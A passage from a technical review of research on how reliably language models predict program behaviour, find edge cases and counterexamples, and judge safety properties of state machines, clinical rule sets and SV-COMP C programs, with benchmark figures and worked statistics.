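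Running code helps with the first difficulty. When Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models tool support on a sample of the calculation errors, 58% were corrected. The second difficulty is closer to what programmers mean by an edge case, and a model that misunderstands the rule may not run any code to check it.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether models that correctly predict a function's output still do so when its input changes slightly. They took 684 short Python functions from CRUXEval, a public benchmark, and made ten altered versions of each input. GPT-5.2 predicted 99.1% of the original outputs but only 79.6% of the new ones, and it got every input right for 56% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy stayed at 99%, and it got every input right for 97% of the functions.

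GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in 44% of the functions, where it got more than 40% of the inputs wrong. It made no mistakes on the other 56%. If the errors had been spread randomly, it would have made no mistakes on only about a tenth of the functions. A single correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the function.

GPT-5.2 may have done so well on the original inputs because it had memorised answers from the public benchmark. Its accuracy also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables, when they rewrote the code without changing its meaning, and when they changed only the prompt. Settings may matter too, because Spiess and colleagues used each company's defaults, which can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. That might be why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 96.6% on the new inputs.

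Some of the altered inputs made a function stop with an exception, a Python error such as reading past the end of a list. GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception in 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. The prompt asked for an output value and didn't mention exceptions. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about exceptions, the scores rose to 81% and 98%. Most of the failures were therefore due to the prompt rather than an inability to follow the code. A model asked only for a function's result may not report errors that it would have predicted if asked about them.

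On inputs that run normally, a prompt that mentioned both exceptions and data types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 76%, partly because the model now predicted exceptions that did not occur. The other two models' accuracy did not fall.

### Recognising cases and listing them

The models in code-logic-bench named about 60% of the edge cases in a program, but they might have recognised the rest if shown them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies this gap between recognising and listing, mostly outside code. In one experiment, a model sees 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judges the words one at a time or lists all those that fit. Its answers are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses words or includes wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing.

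The models understood the rule. When they wrote it as a short Python function instead, three smaller Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The gap between listing and judging also depended on answering without step-by-step reasoning. With such reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about the same as its score for judging.

So models can recognise items that they leave out of a list, at least when they answer without reasoning first. It is unclear whether this holds for a program's edge cases, because there the model has to work out the rule from the code before it can apply it. Another word-list result may matter more to anyone who uses a model to review a list of edge cases. Models were far better at noticing a word that Chen and colleagues had wrongly added than one that they had removed. A model can see a wrong entry by reading the list, but to find a missing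 one it has to work out the list again.

In the experiment on code, the model reads a description of a function and writes a test suite for it without seeing the programs that the tests will check. The Qwen2.5 models judged individual solutions well, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.90. On one set of 164 problems, their test suites rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The suites usually rejected correct solutions because a test expected the wrong output. Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong values in Qwen2.5-14B's suites with the outputs of a correct program. The share of suites that accepted this program rose from 21% to 69%, and the suites still rejected about 95% of the wrong solutions.

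This is the reverse of VIBEPASS, where models had trouble finding the input but little trouble with the output. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Only one of the several inputs in a suite has to expose a mistake, and the mistakes here came from small models working on short exercises. A VIBEPASS test has a single input, which must trigger one particular fault in a solution to a hard problem. The VIBEPASS models were also much stronger than Qwen2.5-14B and so better at calculating outputs. Reasoning raised the share of correct solutions accepted by the suites of one newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, from 49% to 79%, but did not improve the suites of another, GPT-5.1.

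A test can also miss a fault when its expected output matches the program's wrong answer. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites written by language models detected at most about 30% of the faults in generated code, even when fault-triggering inputs and explicit specifications were supplied.

### When the search finds nothing

Checking each counterexample against a correct reference program removes false alarms but not misses. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 programs are faulty and that a model breaks 49.9% of them, the average in VIBEPASS when models did not know whether there was a fault. That leaves 900 programs the model did not break, of which about 100, or 11%, are faulty. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 75.1%, 50 out of 850 would be faulty, or 6%. An unsuccessful search therefore lowers the chance that a program is faulty from the initial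 20%, but by how much depends on how well the faults are hidden, which the user does not know.

Ordinary software also seldom comes with a correct reference program. In one of REFUTE's experiments, the models had to write their own slow but simple solution and compare the submission with it on random inputs. About 35% of all attempts ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's simple solution was wrong. A formal specification can replace the reference program and guide the search, but someone has to write it correctly.

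Repeating the same method may not help much, because the faults it missed are likely to be the harder ones. A different method can do better. The random search broke 6% of the REFUTE submissions that o3-mini had failed to break with any of its other strategies, although its overall success rate was no higher.

Tests written by experts leave gaps too. When Shi and colleagues added their models' breaking inputs to a public collection of contest tests, the share of incorrect submissions that the tests rejected rose from about 86% to 96% on problems with a single correct output. The hardest cases in REFUTE were faulty submissions that had passed every official test before a person found an input that broke them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini found a counterexample for only about 4% of these.

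## Yes-or-no questions about rules and state machines

Two studies from 2026 asked language models whether small decision systems always obey a given rule, and got very different results. On code-logic-bench, the benchmark of 50 Python state machines, five models averaged 0.635 out of 1 for their yes-or-no conclusions. On CIV-Bench, a collection of clinical rules introduced in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged all 832 systems correctly. The two figures measure different things, which explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

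### One score for the verdict and the argument

Lin and colleagues call their measure direction accuracy. Their grader models chose a score for each answer from this scale:

| Score | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Right conclusion, sound reasoning |
| 0.75 | Right conclusion, flawed or incomplete reasoning |
| 0.5 | Partly right |
| 0.25 | Wrong conclusion, but some relevant factors identified |
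| 0 | Completely wrong |

The mean of 0.635 is therefore not the share of questions the models got right. A model would score 0.75 if it always reached the right verdict by a flawed argument, or if it answered three quarters of the questions perfectly and got the rest completely wrong.

A mean score of 0.635 is compatible with anywhere from about 27% to 85% of answers reaching the right conclusion. Every right conclusion earns at least 0.75, so the share can be at most 0.635/0.75, or about 85%. The share is lowest if every right conclusion earned 1 and every other answer earned 0.5. If c is the share, then c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.635, which gives c = 27%. If the graders never gave 0.5, the lower limit rises to 51%.

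Nobody can calculate a false-safe rate from this measure either, because a wrong conclusion counts the same whether the model called a faulty system safe or a correct one faulty, and Lin and colleagues do not report the two errors separately. They justify the measure by the danger of "claiming a system is safe when it has critical vulnerabilities", but the two wrong conclusions they describe are false alarms. In a data protection system, a model concluded that a privacy property could fail because it misread how boundary conditions pass through the compliance checks. In an autonomous driving system, a model claimed that a property about sensor reliability could fail. The formal analysis showed that both properties always hold. These errors could waste a team's time on needless repairs, but they would not lead it to release a faulty system.

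### Does urgent, valuable air freight always get emergency routing?

The transport program from the 117-region example led to another false alarm, this time with the models' reasoning included. The program switches on emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold. Lin and colleagues asked whether emergency routing always switches on for an approved air route if the cargo is worth more than 100,000 and `time_critical` is below 24.

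Those are two of the conditions, so only one of the other two needs to hold, a cost below 1,000 or a time below 72 hours. The cost condition can fail, because an air route has a base cost of 500, which a storm multiplies by 3 and a war zone by 4, so it can reach 6,000. The time condition always holds, because an air route has a base time of 8 hours and weather multiplies that by 3 at most, giving a maximum of 24 hours. The third condition is therefore met whatever the route costs, and the answer is yes.

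A reader has to calculate the 24-hour maximum to be sure of this, and the answer depends on the numbers. If the base time were 24 hours, an air route could take 72 hours and fail the time condition. An expensive route would then meet only two conditions, and the answer would be no.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered yes. Grok Code Fast 1 answered no. It correctly noted that a route costing exactly 1,000 fails the cost condition, but it overlooked the time condition and concluded that only two conditions were left. Claude Opus 4.5 also began with "No", citing the 6,000 route, but changed its answer to yes after finding that the longest possible flight was 24 hours. The paper does not give Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer.

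Running the program on such a route, with the other values from the question, would have disproved Grok's objection, because emergency routing would have come on. Claude's reversal shows that the way people collect verdicts can change the results. A script that recorded only the first word of Claude's answer would have logged a false alarm, and a prompt that allowed only one word might have produced one.

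By contrast, all five models correctly worked out when this program refuses to send standard cargo by air. The code contains the answer almost word for word in two conditions, `air_grounded` and `extreme_risk`. A model had to find them and see that both apply to standard cargo, without doing any arithmetic. It may also have helped that the question was whether the program can "ever" refuse, since one example is enough to show that it can.

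Two questions about one program are too few to show which of these mattered. They do show that a model can judge a property correctly without understanding the whole state space well. GPT-5.2 answered both questions correctly, although its estimate of 3 scenarios for sea transport was the furthest from 117.

### 832 clinical rule sets

The CIV-Bench team works at Waymark, a US organisation that provides free medical and social services to Medicaid patients. Each item in the benchmark pairs a safety property with a small system that may or may not obey it. The system breaks the property in 612 items and obeys it in 220.

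Some of the systems are lists of rules for a single consultation, with priorities that settle conflicts. A simplified medication item might have one rule against recommending a certain painkiller to patients on blood thinners and a higher-priority rule to recommend it for severe pain. The property is that no patient on blood thinners ever gets this recommendation, and a patient on blood thinners with severe pain is a counterexample. Another property in the benchmark is that marking a critical measurement as unknown never makes a patient's case less urgent.

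The other systems are state machines that follow a patient over several visits. For example, if a clinician records an unmet social need, it has to stay open until some event resolves it. In one faulty item, a maintenance step closes the need several visits later although nobody has resolved it.

The Waymark team established the right answers by exhaustive search. A script tried every possible input to each list of rules and explored every reachable state of each state machine. Every faulty item comes with a counterexample, or *witness*, which the team confirmed by running the system on it. Unlike code-logic-bench, Waymark did not use a language model in this step.

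The team gave the same items to GPT-5.5, the strongest model available to the team at the time, and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a local machine. Each model saw the rules and the property with neutral names, so that the names could not reveal the answer. It had one attempt per item and had to reply that the property holds or that the system violates it, with a witness for any violation. For comparison, the team also tested each system on 1,000 random inputs or event sequences.

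| Method | Faulty items not flagged (of 612) | False-safe verdicts | False alarms (of 220) | Witnesses that worked | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 6 | 11 | 93.1% | 30.2 |
| Random testing | 43 | 43 | 0 | 100% | 0.004 |

Before running the comparison, the team registered the hypothesis that a solver-based verifier would find more violations than the other methods. This prediction was wrong because neither the verifier nor GPT-5.5 made any errors.

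Qwen3-8B made all its mistakes in one part of the benchmark, a "stress tier" of deliberately hard items that the team does not consider typical of clinical practice. Some of these items contain one dangerous override among many irrelevant rules. In others, the model must decide whether any combination of whole numbers within given ranges leads to a forbidden recommendation. Qwen failed to flag 10 of the 84 faulty items in this tier, or 12%. The preprint counts six of the ten as false-safe verdicts and does not explain the other four. Qwen flagged all 528 faulty items in the realistic clinical domains and raised no false alarms there.

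However, some of its correct verdicts came with faulty witnesses. About 7% of its witnesses failed when the team ran them, and its 11 false alarms can't account for all of those failures. Sultan and colleagues found the same pattern with programs that never stop.

Of the 263 systems that passed random testing, 43 (16%) were faulty. Of the systems Qwen judged safe, about 3% were faulty. Both figures reflect the benchmark's high proportion of faulty items, almost three quarters.

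### How much zero errors can prove

GPT-5.5 caught all 612 faulty items. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 99.4% to 100%, so its miss rate could be as high as about 0.6%. A model with that miss rate would have about a 1 in 40 chance of catching all 612. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is higher, at 1.7%, because only 220 items could produce a false alarm.

Even these bounds assume that the items are independent. Scripts generated the benchmark, so many items probably share a template and differ only in details. A model that can solve one of them can probably solve the others, so 612 similar items provide less evidence than 612 unrelated ones. The bounds also apply only to items of this kind, not to Python programs or a hospital's actual rules, which, according to the preprint, would probably be larger and involve continuous doses and time intervals.

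### What random tests and physicians missed

Random testing never raises a false alarm in this setting, because it reports a violation only after seeing one. But it misses rare triggers, and triggers that need longer sequences of events are rarer. Suppose each visit can bring one of four events and a fault needs one exact sequence of three. There are 64 possible sequences, and 1,000 random trials are almost certain to include the right one. If the fault needs an exact sequence of six, there are 4,096 possible sequences, and the chance falls to 22%.

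CIV-Bench records a *depth* for each item. For a list of rules, depth is the number of conditions that must coincide, and for a state machine it is the number of visits the violation must span. Random testing found every fault up to a depth of four, but only 56.5% at a depth of six and 35.7% at a depth of twelve. It also found every fault at a depth of eight, which the team attributes to a different mix of items, so depth is only a rough guide to how rare a trigger is. Of the 43 faults that random testing missed, 27 were in the realistic domains, and all 27 unfolded over several visits. GPT-5.5 found every fault. Qwen's detection rate fell to 78.6% at a depth of twelve, although the published percentages imply that only 14 faulty items have that depth.

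Three physicians, from internal, emergency and hospital medicine, independently judged a subset of 30 items, again with neutral names. By majority vote, they identified 16 of the 20 faulty systems and wrongly flagged one of the 10 correct ones. They found every fault up to a depth of three, three of four at depth four, and one of four at depth six. On the same items, random testing found 18 of the 20 faults and the language model found all 20.

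The physicians also disagreed considerably, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With 20 faulty items, the majority's detection rate of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The panel is a weak substitute for human code reviewers because physicians do not normally trace priorities through a list of abstractly named rules. Programmers who do this for a living might have done better.

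### Why the two results differ

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. CIV-Bench gives full credit for a correct verdict and checks the witness separately, by running it. Under that rule, the models in code-logic-bench could have scored up to 85%. A few of the remaining errors could come from the grading or the reference answers, since both involved language models.

GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models Lin and colleagues tested, but this can't be the main reason. Qwen3-8B is older and much smaller than the leading models in code-logic-bench, yet it made no mistakes in the realistic domains of CIV-Bench, so the items in those domains must be easier for a language model to judge.

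One likely reason is their size. Every variable in CIV-Bench is a yes-or-no value, a category from an ordered list, or a whole number within a fixed range. For a sense of scale, a published guideline on infants with fever, which the Waymark team encoded separately, covers 53 ages in days and five yes-or-no findings, or 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 cases. The transport program also has only a few categories, but its cargo value can be any number, and the answer to the air freight question depended on a maximum that the models had to calculate. Arithmetic alone does not make the newer model fail, though, since GPT-5.5 solved all the whole-number puzzles in the stress tier.

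Presentation probably matters too. In CIV-Bench the model gets only the rules and the property, in a clean, uniform format. In code-logic-bench it gets a whole Python program and a question in English, so it first has to find the relevant lines and work out what the question means. The neutral names seem to have had little effect on accuracy. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports that GPT-5.5's detection rate did not change when they were introduced. They do rule out one way of getting the answers without reasoning about the rules.

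Requiring a witness may have prevented some false alarms. To report a violation, a model has to name a specific patient or sequence of events, and while working through that case it may notice that the property holds. Neither team tested this by asking the same questions with and without the requirement.

Research on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, suggests that asking yes-or-no questions is not enough by itself to get reliable answers. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) gave GPT-5 contracts written in Solidity, a language for writing such programs, each with a property described in plain English. The model had to answer whether the property was true, false or unknown, explain its reasoning, and give a counterexample if the answer was false. The study calls GPT-5 "surprisingly effective" on a large set of these tasks, but the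 model judged some false properties to be true and some true ones to be false.

Its counterexamples were also harder to check than the witnesses in CIV-Bench. *Neuroforger* (2026), by the same team, examines one in which GPT-5 describes an attack that uses two extra contracts. The description is intuitively correct, but confirming it takes considerable effort because someone has to write those contracts and run the attack. A CIV-Bench witness is a list of values or events that a script can replay immediately.

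## Safety verdicts on C programs with known answers

The loop that subtracts 2 comes from the software verification competition SV-COMP, which has a public collection of tens of thousands of programs with recorded answers. In the first half of 2026, three research teams gave C programs from this collection to language models. These programs have features that the clinical rule sets lacked, such as memory that has to be released, integers that overflow and threads that interfere with each other. Verification tools compete on the same collection every year, so the models' results can be compared with theirs.

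### How the competition scores a verdict

Each task in SV-COMP consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. The 2026 competition ran 61 verifiers on C programs. Beyer and Strejček, who chaired it, describe a scoring scheme in use since 2021 and list only the outcomes that earn or lose points. Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, adds that an answer of "unknown" scores zero.

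| Verifier's answer | Points if the property holds | Points if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +2 | −32 |
| Unsafe | −16 | +1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

A wrong "safe" loses twice as many points as a wrong "unsafe", but a right "safe" also gains twice as many as a right "unsafe", so a tool needs the same confidence for either answer. If q is the probability that the property holds, answering "safe" gains points on average when 2q > 32(1 − q), or when q is above 16/17 (about 94%). Answering "unsafe" gains points on average when 1 − q > 16q, so the probability of a violation must also be above 16/17. A tool that is less sure than this of both answers should answer "unknown".

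A verifier gets the point for a correct "unsafe" verdict only if it also supplies a witness that a separate tool confirms. For some properties, including memory safety, the competition has no witness format for "safe" verdicts, so a verifier gets the points for a correct one without supplying a witness.

The expected verdicts can be wrong. Teams inspect the results and can challenge a task, and the organisers exclude tasks that change late in the process. The published SV-COMP (2026) results list 121 excluded C tasks. In the same results, the program is safe, meaning that the property being checked holds, in 67% of all C tasks. That share is 81% for tasks on concurrent programs, 63% for those on termination and 48% for those on memory safety.

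### Fourteen models on 500 tasks

Bayer and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and Amazon Web Services, published the broadest of the three studies in May 2026. Their balanced set of 500 tasks has 100 for each of the five properties listed earlier. Each program fits in a single file, with a median length of 56 lines and a maximum of 398. The team removed all comments because they might give away the answer.

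Each of 14 models judged every task four times. Each was prompted to go through the code step by step and finish with "OKAY" or "ERROR". Bayer and colleagues switched off the optional thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. In the one run they analysed in detail, only 57 of 6,994 answers were unreadable, so counting such answers as errors made little difference to the averages below. All figures below are percentages.

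| Model | Holding properties confirmed | Violations caught | Violations caught in programs of 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 86.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.7 | 85.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.8 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 93.7 | 74.8 | 58.3 |
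| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8 | 50.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| Devstral 2 | 97.2 | 42.1 | 13.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 93.8 | 41.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 | 16.1 |

Almost every model was better at confirming that a property holds than at noticing that it does not. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 8% of the violations, and four models missed more than half. In the run analysed in detail, the 14 models together gave 1,069 false-safe verdicts and raised 148 false alarms, although the test contained as many faulty programs as correct ones. (Bayer and colleagues also sorted these misses by cause, and the most common was overlooking the edge case that triggers the fault.)

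Larger models did not reliably miss fewer violations. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, caught half of them, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion, caught 84%. Part of the difference is that GPT-OSS-20B called programs faulty more often, including many more of the correct ones. But it was still right on 84% of all tasks, compared with 74% for Mistral Large 3.

The faults were not always obscure. One task asks whether a short C loop always ends. In Python it looks like this, where a and b start as arbitrary integers:

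```
while a > 0 and b > 0:
    if a < b:
        a, b = b, a    # swap the two
    elif a > b:
        b = a
    else:
        a -= 1
```

If a starts at 4 and b at 5, the first branch swaps them, the second raises b to 5, and the third lowers a to 4, which returns both variables to their starting values. Seven of the 14 models gave the wrong verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued that the loop must end because a keeps decreasing, but overlooked that the swap raises it again. Tracing the branches shows that the loop runs for ever from every pair of positive starting values except 1 and 1, so working through almost any example by hand would have exposed the mistake.

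### Memory faults and longer programs

The next table gives the percentage of violations caught for each property by four of the models, and the average of all 14.

| Property | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Mean of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 85.5 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| Unreachability | 89.0 | 84.0 | 67.5 | 52.0 | 64.9 |
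| No overflow | 100 | 92.0 | 85.5 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| No data race | 96.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 | 54.5 | 71.3 |
| Termination | 89.0 | 100 | 85.0 | 47.5 | 79.3 |

On average, the models missed memory faults most often. Claude Opus 4.7 caught every overflow but missed about seven of the 50 memory faults. With only 50 faulty programs per property, a gap of a few percentage points between two models is a difference of one or two programs.

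GPT-OSS-120B caught every program that might run forever, but it confirmed termination for only 76.5% of the programs that do stop, and for only 58.3% of those longer than 100 lines. Mistral Large 3 had the opposite bias, confirming all the terminating programs but missing more than half of those that might run forever.

Every model missed a larger share of violations in longer programs, usually without raising many more false alarms. Mistral Large 3 caught 50.2% of all violations but only 12.5% of those in programs of 101 to 400 lines. It called nearly all programs of that length safe, so it still confirmed 98.5% of the properties that held. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 92.0% of all violations and 82.8% of those in the longer programs.

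The published percentages are consistent with only 48 faulty programs in this range of lengths. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore runs from roughly 70% to 91%, and judging the same programs four times does not narrow it. Length may not be the direct cause of the decline, and the kind of program probably matters too. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines and 82.8% across the whole range, which implies that it caught about 90% in the 20 faulty programs longer than 200 lines.

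Bayer and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real software, because none of the programs exceeds 400 lines. That is plausible for faults that span many files. But many of these tasks are meant to challenge verification tools, so the average line of SV-COMP code may be harder to reason about than that of a company's code.

### How far to trust a "safe" verdict

The miss rates come from a balanced test, but about 80% of the tasks in the full 2025 collection are safe. The earlier formula for the share of safe verdicts that are wrong can account for this difference. Out of 1,000 programs with the full collection's mix, 200 would be faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 would call 16 of those safe, along with 786 of the 800 correct programs, so about 2% of its safe verdicts would be wrong. For Mistral Large 3, the share would be 11%.

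These percentages are calculated from published rates, and nobody has measured them directly. They count the few unreadable answers as safe verdicts, which slightly overstates the risk. Before any model checks them, 20% of the programs are faulty. A safe verdict from Claude Opus 4.7 cuts that risk by a factor of ten, while one from Mistral Large 3 cuts it by a little less than half. With the rates for programs of 101 to 400 lines, the shares rise to 4% and 18%, so a safe verdict from Mistral Large 3 barely lowers the risk for longer programs.

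The share of safe verdicts that are wrong depends just as much on the property being checked. Claude Opus 4.7 confirmed every memory-safe program in the test. But if its rates carried over to SV-COMP's 2026 memory-safety tasks, about 14% of its safe verdicts would be wrong, because 52% of those tasks are faulty. The same calculation gives 1% for data races, where the model misses fewer faults and only 22% of the tasks are faulty.

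At these rates, Claude Opus 4.7 would earn about 1.0 of a possible 1.8 competition points per task on the mix with 80% safe programs, if it didn't have to provide witnesses. Mistral Large 3 would lose 1.8 points per task, a much worse score than a tool would get by answering "unknown" to everything.

These results are for models with thinking switched off. Bayer and colleagues repeated the test on two of them with thinking on. Qwen3-32B caught 77.8% of the violations, up from 56.9%, with almost no change in its false alarms, and its detection rate for memory faults rose from 39% to 69%. The smaller Qwen3-8B did no better, and its reasoning could use up the space for the answer before it reached a verdict. Thinking helped it only after extra training on the output of an analysis tool. DeepSeek R1, which has reasoning built in, also did no better than DeepSeek V3.2. The main table may therefore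 understate what some of these models can do, but the study doesn't show by how much for Claude Opus 4.7.

### When a model raises too many alarms

In the second study from May 2026, the errors tended to be in the opposite direction. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) mainly tests a method from the University of California, Riverside, in which a model summarises a program function by function. It also tests a baseline that puts the whole program into a single prompt, which is closest to what an ordinary user does.

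The tasks come from SV-COMP 2026 and cover memory safety, memory leaks and integer overflow. Li and Song divide them into three groups. The Juliet programs are synthetic, and the fault in each is usually obvious and confined to one place. The data-structure programs require reasoning about linked lists, arrays and other objects in memory. The control-flow group is small, but many of its programs come from real software, including Windows drivers and the encryption library OpenSSL.

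The paper reports true and false positives but defines a positive inconsistently. One sentence defines it as a program that satisfies the property. But the scoring formula subtracts 32 points for a false negative, which is SV-COMP's penalty for calling a faulty program safe. The discussion also describes a model with few false negatives as good at finding bugs, and an appendix describes a false negative as an unsafe program that the model labels safe. The table below uses this second definition, in which a positive is a bug. If the single sentence were right, the two columns of results would swap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have called a fifth of the faulty programs safe.

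| Model, single prompt | Programs | Faulty programs called safe | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Juliet | 0 of 897 | 153 of 814 |
| | Data structure | 13 of 248 | 110 of 480 |
| | Control flow | 5 of 84 | 4 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Juliet | 4 of 897 | 307 of 814 |
| | Data structure | 26 of 249 | 176 of 480 |
| | Control flow | 35 of 85 | 7 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (compressed) | Juliet | 44 of 897 | 63 of 814 |
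| | Data structure | 130 of 249 | 42 of 480 |
| | Control flow | 44 of 85 | 1 of 23 |

Across all three groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 1.5% of the faulty programs safe, but it flagged 20% of the correct ones. The Juliet counts may be provisional, because the table's caption still describes those runs as unfinished.

A model's miss rate on one kind of program can be a poor predictor of its miss rate on another. Qwen3.5-27B missed 5% of the faults in the Juliet programs and 52% in each of the other groups. At the Juliet rate, it would have missed about four of the 85 faulty control-flow programs, but it missed 44.

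Li and Song compared their models with the three leading memory-safety verifiers in SV-COMP 2026. The comparison covered 2,786 tasks, slightly more than the roughly 2,550 in the single-prompt runs.

| Verifier | Faulty programs called safe | Correct programs flagged | Answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 (9%) |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 (11%) |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 (32%) |

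The verifiers almost never gave a wrong verdict, but they gave no verdict on many tasks. Nearly all of CPAchecker's "unknown" answers were in the data-structure group, where it caught 168 of 259 faulty programs and answered "unknown" for the other 91. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 235 of 248 faulty programs in that group, but about a third of its alarms there were false. A team hunting for bugs might therefore find more with the model, if the team had time to check the alarms.

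Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do very badly under the competition's rules. Before any weighting by category, its single-prompt verdicts add up to −1,537 points, compared with 3,904 for CPAchecker. It lost 4,272 points for false alarms and 576 for calling faulty programs safe.

In the test by Bayer and colleagues, errors leaned towards "safe": Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 13.5% of the memory faults and wrongly rejected 5.5% of the memory-safe programs. In Li and Song's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, errors leaned towards "unsafe". The newer model, the different programs or the different prompts could explain the change. Bayer and colleagues told the models to answer "OKAY" if the property in question held, even if the code had other problems. Li and Song asked for a check of the program's safety requirements that reports every issue found, which may make a model more likely to name one. Neither team gave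 the same model both prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown. If it is large, a lower miss rate may reflect a prompt that asks for issues rather than a better reading of the code.

### Whether a program stops

In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, Sultan and colleagues tested five models on all 2,328 programs in SV-COMP 2025's termination category. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-32B, Meta's open model CWM and GPT-4o. All except GPT-4o reasoned before answering. Sultan and colleagues allowed the answer "unknown" in their prompt, which Bayer and colleagues did not. They also warned the models that wrong answers lose points, and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most.

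The team collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. One score uses a single answer picked at random. The other uses ten answers and records a verdict only if all ten agree, and "unknown" otherwise.

| Model or verifier | Score with one answer | Score when ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
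| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |
| PROTON | 3,685 | |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | |
| AProVE | 2,219 | |

The maximum was 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every verifier except PROTON, the winner of the category. The models were not official entrants, and the comparison does not equalise computing costs. (The competition is open to such tools. For 2026, SV-COMP required any entry that uses a language model to carry the label "ai".)

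Requiring agreement helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points because it now abstained more often. It answered "unknown" only 2% of the time on its own, but its ten answers disagreed on 23% of the programs, and these evidently included many of its heavily penalized errors. GPT-5's answers disagreed on only 3%. Requiring agreement can't remove an error that a model makes every time, but it is an easy way to find verdicts that depend on chance.

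Small differences in these scores mean little because the competition gives the four groups of termination tasks equal weight, although one has 34 programs and another has about 1,800. Under the scoring formula, one wrong "terminates" verdict lowers the score by about 550 points in the smallest group and 10 in the largest. GPT-5 finished 165 points behind PROTON, so one program could account for the whole gap.

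Sultan and colleagues do not report what share of non-terminating programs each model missed, but it can be calculated from two of their percentages. GPT-5 supplied a valid witness for 40.7% of all the non-terminating programs and for 41.4% of those it correctly identified. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it identified about 98% of the non-terminating programs. The same calculation gives 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caught only 85% of the termination violations in the test by Bayer and colleagues. That later test had thinking off and used 50 faulty programs from a different selection, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference is what one would expect if reasoning first, or a warning about penalties, makes a model more careful.

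### Right verdicts with invalid witnesses

The figure of 41.4% also means that GPT-5 gave no valid witness for most of its correct verdicts of non-termination. Each witness was a graph of program states containing a cycle, and the verifier UAutomizer checked whether the program could follow that cycle forever. The share of correct verdicts with a valid witness was 41% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 31% for CWM, 27% for GPT-4o and 25% for Qwen3-32B.

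Most witnesses described a path that the checker rejected. Formatting was a smaller problem, as none of GPT-5's witnesses had formatting errors and only about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. The test was somewhat stricter than the competition, which accepts a witness if any one of several checkers confirms it.

Invalid witnesses barely lowered the models' scores. A correct "terminates" verdict earns two points, and Sultan and colleagues did not ask for a witness with it. About two thirds of the programs terminate, so these verdicts account for roughly four fifths of the available points before weighting. A model could earn nearly all of those points without proving that any program runs for ever. The high scores are therefore good evidence that the models can recognise which programs terminate, but weak evidence that they can show why a program does not.

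The gap was much smaller on short programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph 80% of the time for 40 non-terminating programs with at most two inputs. It succeeded 87% of the time when it could instead state the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. On 40 other programs, whose conditions involve products or squares, it stated the condition correctly 77% of the time. When it failed, it usually left out a check that the program makes before the loop starts, or described only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

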